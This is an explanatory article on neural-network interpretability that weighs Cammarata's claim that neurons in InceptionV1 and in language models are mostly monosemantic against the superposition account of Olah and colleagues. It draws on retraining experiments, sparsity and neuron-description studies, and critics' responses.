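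Ablations have a different weakness. Removing neurons one at a time can miss a working readout that draws on many of them. Suppose a car excites 100 neurons by 0.1 each, and a readout has a weight of 0.1 from each of them. The car contributes 1 in total, and removing one neuron lowers this by only 0.01. It would be better to cut every connection from 4c:447 to the dog neurons at once, leaving its other connections in place, and to compare the result with cutting the same number of equally strong connections elsewhere.

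If the network stores the car in those neurons, this cut should lower the scores for sports cars and minivans from every angle. If the neurons detect things facing the camera, the cut should mostly affect the scores for cars seen head-on. If the connections are accidental, the car scores should hardly change, and some dog scores might improve slightly.

### Does a missing readout refute superposition?

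If Cammarata is right that nothing reads the combination, the network wasn't storing the car there for later use. Olah and colleagues gave that storage as the purpose of the mixing, so they would lose most of their reason for calling polysemantic neurons "deliberate".

Even if the car signal is useless, layer 4d could still have superposition, which depends on all of the layer's features. Other features there could share neurons, and later layers could read them correctly.

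Whether the dog neurons represent cars depends on what "represent" means. Someone outside the network could perhaps train a classifier to recover "car" from their activity, even if no neuron in 4e does so. If being recoverable is enough, the dog neurons represent cars, but they don't if a later layer must also use the information. Cammarata's argument depends on the stricter definition, which is reasonable here because the 2020 account was about retrieval by the network itself.

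Even if the car signal is unused, it could still interfere with the dog features, as in the four-neuron example. Negative weights that cancelled the signal would show that it interfered with the dog circuit. That would fit accidental mixing better than Cammarata's reading, in which the signal correctly indicates that something faces forward.

Finding a readout wouldn't prove superposition either, because a layer can spread its features over several neurons without having more features than neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

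### Sharing a neuron for direction

雷峰网 describes the car signal as picking up a "facing forward" label before it divides between the car and dog circuits. But a neuron outputs only one number at each position. A value of 1 caused by a car is identical to a value of 1 caused by a dog, so a neuron for things facing the camera can't send the two to different places. Even if cars and dogs share the neuron because both can face the camera, later neurons still have to separate them by combining its output with that of other neurons in 4d that respond differently to the two, perhaps ones for wheels or fur.

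On this reading, the circuit looks a lot like a union over cases. This is an inference from the wiring 雷峰网 describes, in which evidence for a car's front and evidence for a dog's face both feed one neuron that responds to either. The dog-head circuit has the same form, but it keeps the kind of animal and discards the direction it faces. The car circuit would signal that something faces forward without distinguishing a car from a dog. A neuron for huskies doesn't need the direction, and it can use the "facing forward" signal only with other evidence that the object is a dog.

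Keeping kind and direction in separate neurons is economical. With 100 kinds of object and three directions, one neuron for every combination would take 300 neurons, while one for each kind and one for each direction takes 103. The cost is that the network can lose track of which direction belongs to which object. Take four neurons, for "dog", "car", "front" and "side":

| What is present | Dog | Car | Front | Side |
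|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog from the front and car from the side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog from the side and car from the front | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No later layer can distinguish these two scenes using only the four neurons. The scheme works only if dogs and cars rarely appear in the same part of a photograph, which is the condition Olah and colleagues gave for superposition.

Whether the new reading gets rid of superposition therefore depends partly on what counts as a feature. The layer has 300 features in 103 neurons if "dog from the front" and "car from the front" each count as one, but only 103 features if the kinds and the directions are the features. Cammarata's word "composition" suggests the second way of counting, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also treats compositional representation as separate from superposition. The second way is more useful for reading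 the network, because one can then state what each neuron means without listing the objects that activate it.

### The missing second example

Cammarata writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the shape the 2020 account describes. In that shape, a pure neuron in one layer spreads its signal over neurons in the next layer that mainly serve other functions, and a later layer recovers it.

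This absence is stronger evidence the more circuits people have traced. If one circuit in 20 had this shape, someone who traced 15 circuits would have a 46% chance of finding none. After 100 circuits, the chance would be 0.6%. Many researchers stopped tracing connections between neurons once they believed that superposition made the neurons unreadable, so that belief may have kept them from doing the tracing that would have tested it. Cammarata says that the field fell back on decomposing networks.

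On the other hand, if InceptionV1 routinely stored features this way when it ran short of neurons, its crowded later layers should contain many such circuits. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the network's neurons and should have found more than one, but they published only one.

Olah doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the new reading of the circuit, and no one else seems to have published a test of it. The critics quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* respond to the essay as a whole. The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, is about language models. It includes two case studies that trace how those models separate a neuron's different meanings, and the same kind of tracing from 4d to 4e could show where InceptionV1 separates cars from dogs.

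## Does a network mix unrelated features when it runs short of neurons?

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that networks mix unrelated features because they have too few neurons to give each feature its own. This could be true of other neurons even if the team misread the car circuit. Cammarata describes the proposal as a second learning principle, in which a network groups related features while it has enough neurons, then starts to combine unrelated features that rarely interfere. To test this, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with fewer neurons in one layer, with a newer design, and at many sizes.

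### Ten neurons in place of 480

Layer 3b normally has 480 neurons. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata reduced it to ten and retrained the network from scratch. Since no connections skip a module, everything that reaches the later layers has to pass through those ten neurons.

After a 48-fold cut in the number of neurons, all ten that the layer had were reportedly easy to interpret, and each covered more than a neuron in the ordinary layer does. A cut that large should have produced a lot of sharing if a shortage makes unrelated features share neurons. One neuron responded to curves and rings, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles. It looks like a union over cases, since it doesn't distinguish orientations but still has a simple description. Two others covered many kinds of circle.

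This result is evidence against the idea that any shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixing. It is weaker evidence against the 2022 theory of Elhage and colleagues, in which sharing neurons helps only when features are sparse. Under their bound from compressed sensing, with its unknown constant set to 1, ten neurons can hold 480 features only if each feature is present at fewer than about 0.4% of positions, because $480\times 0.0037\times\ln(1/0.0037)\approx 10$. Curves and patches of texture are probably more common than that, so the theory also predicts that the network will drop or merge most of them. A cut to 120 neurons would have been a better test, since the limit would then be about 12%.

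A convolutional network can also preserve orientation in a way that the toy models can't. The curves-and-rings neuron runs at every position, so an arc activates it at a string of neighbouring positions. A later neuron with a 5x5 window can recover the direction of the bend from the arrangement of those positions. Ten neurons provide 250 numbers in such a window, so the shortage of neurons is less severe than it sounds.

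雷峰网 does not report the narrowed network's accuracy. A large drop would mean that the network had discarded most of what 3b usually represents. If accuracy changed little, the ten neurons would have to carry more information than their short descriptions convey.

### A newer design at the same size

Cammarata's team had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, and 雷峰网 reports that the usual estimate is about 5%. Cammarata then retrained the network with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons in the retrained network are easy to interpret, and that the rest of the network is broadly interpretable too.

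A shortage of neurons doesn't easily explain why the original was so much messier, since both versions are the same size and learned from the same photographs. A shortage would also be surprising in the last layer, which has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 categories, enough for each category to have its own.

However, a new design can change how much each layer has to represent. Cammarata writes that architectural problems made the later layers "overflow", which sounds like some sort of shortage. If the changes included connections that skip a layer, for instance, information could bypass layers that don't use it. Each layer would then have to represent fewer features, which would reduce the shortage without adding neurons.

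The 99% figure also depends on what counts as interpretable. Cammarata's team judged neurons from images made with the newer kind of feature visualization that they also applied to 4e:55. 雷峰网 reports a similar figure, over 99%, for the last layer of modern networks such as ConvNeXt. Neither its article nor the summary of Cammarata's essay gives a scoring rule, the number of judges or a comparison with random combinations of neurons. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 99% comes from the judges' skill at finding descriptions. Cammarata has put the retrained network online, so other people can inspect its neurons.

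Better tools account for some of the improvement from 5%. 雷峰网 says the original InceptionV1 also became much more interpretable when the team looked at it with the new methods. But Cammarata retrained the original design and still finds its deep layers messy, so the architecture seems to matter too.

### From one car neuron to many

Cammarata also trained versions of the newer network across a 300-fold range of size and found them broadly interpretable at every scale. A neuron that covers many kinds of car in a smaller version splits into neurons for specific cars in a larger one. If "size" means the number of weights and the depth stays fixed, the number of neurons per layer varies about 17-fold, because the number of weights between two layers grows with the square of their width.

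The small versions are a more direct test of the 2020 proposal than the last-layer figure, because a classifier with few neurons has something to gain from mixing. Suppose a last layer has two neurons, each either on or off, for four categories. The table compares two ways of using them:

| Category | Coarse: any car | Coarse: any dog | Mixed: any car | Mixed: sports car or husky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
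| Sports car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minivan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Husky | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Terrier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The coarse neurons can't distinguish a sports car from a minivan. The mixed neurons give every category its own combination, although one of them responds to two unrelated things. Training should therefore favour mixing if the earlier layers can supply the right inputs. Those inputs may be hard to supply, because a neuron for "sports car or husky" needs separate evidence for each, while a neuron for any car can use wheels and windows.

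The same reasoning applies to larger layers. If a last layer had 64 on-off neurons and each category activated only one of them, the network could classify at most 64 of the 1,000 categories correctly. A small network that does much better must use combinations of neurons, or differences in how strongly they respond. The combinations could be sensible, such as "car" with "low and wide", or arbitrary, like the mixed neuron in the table. Cammarata reports only coarser concepts. We would need the small networks' accuracy on similar categories to know whether these coarser concepts account for everything the networks can do.

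### How a neuron grows into new cases

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows from one case into adjacent ones. In one example, a language-model neuron for "iy" came to respond also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would probably call the neuron polysemantic. The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a study of CLIP by Goh, Cammarata, Voss and others. At the time, Cammarata hadn't yet watched neurons grow during training.

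The way training changes weights gives some reason to expect this, at least in networks with ReLUs. If a neuron computes $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to its weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,x & \text{if } w\cdot x+b>0\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An input that leaves the neuron inactive doesn't change its weights, so the neuron can learn a new case only from inputs that already activate it a little.

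Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers has a weight of 0.6 from "yellow", 0.6 from "petals", zero from "round", and a bias of $-0.5$. A rapeseed flower activates it to 0.7. A lemon, which is yellow and round, activates it to 0.1, which is enough for training to adjust the weights. If the weight from "round" rises to 0.6, the lemon activates the neuron to 0.7. After this one step, the neuron also responds to wheels, which share none of these inputs with the flower. A wheel is only round, so its activation rises from zero to 0.1.

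Two cases are "adjacent" if they share active inputs, which doesn't guarantee a sensible relation between them. If cats and cars happened to excite some of the same earlier neurons, a neuron that responds to one could grow to respond to the other. The result would be hard to distinguish from the incidental polysemanticity that Lecomte and colleagues described. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed its least legible neurons, and found that they were growing to cover reasonable neighbouring cases. This is useful evidence, but Cammarata had proposed the theory and also judged whether the steps were reasonable.

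We would expect different features to share a neuron under superposition than under recursive generalization. Under superposition, the best features to combine are those that seldom occur together, and many pairings would work almost equally well. Under recursive generalization, a chain of intermediate cases should connect the features, and those cases should also excite the neuron, as "diy" does.

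Some of those chains should connect features that often occur together. As an illustration, 雷峰网 describes a neuron that spreads from rapeseed flowers to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Suppose flowers and dogs each appear in 1% of photographs. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.01%. A network that used superposition to avoid interference would tend to combine features that occur together less often than this, while growth through a shared setting would combine features that occur together more often. Growth through a shared shape or colour needn't favour features that occur together, so finding one pair that rarely does wouldn't refute Cammarata.

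### Neurons in language models

The essay's larger claim is about language models. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

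In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only 5,203 of these explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects newer models, better tools and a different standard, since naming a neuron's main job is easier than predicting how active it will be across ordinary text.

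Tigges and colleagues ran stricter tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The loss should have risen more if the model stored many features as faint patterns across its neurons, as the 2020 reading of the car circuit requires. But superposition also produces faint activity that is only interference, and removing that would barely raise the loss.

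Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions. A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. In a harder test, the judge simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Most neurons had either one group of related functions or one group that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

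*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies what neurons contribute to the output. It finds that they contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, but this figure doesn't count unrelated triggers. As the paper explains, a neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so two unrelated triggers that produce the same activation lead to the same contribution. The "John" neuron therefore passes the test.

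The result makes it less likely that neurons routinely write unrelated features together, which is also what Linsefors would expect. The contributions also seem useful in practice, since neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

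*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the sparsity result holds in 23 other open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families that don't use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

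They also found that the figure for Goodfire's model depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active group of neurons untouched. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%.

Despite its title, the study measures sparsity, not whether neurons mix unrelated features. A model could use 286,000 neurons per token, and each neuron could still have a clear meaning. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

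### The critics' case

An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon called the essay an important moment in the history of science, according to 雷峰网. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Tigges and colleagues also work at Goodfire, so the results from Anthropic provide valuable evidence from outside the company.

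*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, includes three critical responses to the essay. Chris Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda didn't consider it a significant update to the big picture and, according to the International Business Times, thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

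Hilton's objection is the hardest to answer, because it would apply even if every neuron had one clear function. A list of what each neuron detects doesn't explain how the neurons work together to produce an answer. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token, and these form about 41 billion pairs. Nobody could examine them all, and many behaviours will depend on more than two neurons. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things.

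Potts made the "hunch" comment in October, before either Tigges and colleagues or Shone and Dunlap had published their tests. It now applies less to language models, but it still applies to the retraining experiments on InceptionV1, where the evidence is largely one team's judgement of images. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and describes the news as neither unlimited nor a full solution.

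### Do the image results carry over?

In replies reported by 雷峰网, Cammarata said that better models tend to be easier to interpret, and that the theory has held for old and new convolutional networks and for transformers, the design behind most language models.

One reason to be careful about applying the retraining results to language models is that the narrowed layer 3b had no residual stream around it. In a transformer, information can bypass a layer's neurons, so a network short of neurons may compress features in the residual stream and mix unrelated features fairly little in the neurons themselves. Studies of neurons alone would not detect that compression.

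The other reason is that text contains far rarer features than ImageNet does. The name of a minor historical figure might occur once in a million tokens. For features that rare, the compressed-sensing bound allows about 72,000 per dimension, compared with 22 for features present in 1% of inputs. Superposition can therefore help a language model much more than an image classifier with 1,000 categories. Even if InceptionV1 learns coarser concepts when it runs short of neurons, a language model might still mix its rarest features.

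It is also unclear how far results from open language models apply to the most capable ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work and expects at least some of it to transfer, but points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods work on the labs' unpublished architectures.

None of these studies repeated the 3b experiment in a language model by reducing the number of neurons in one layer and retraining on the same text. Comparing existing small and large models isn't a good substitute, because the large ones have more neurons but also store more facts.
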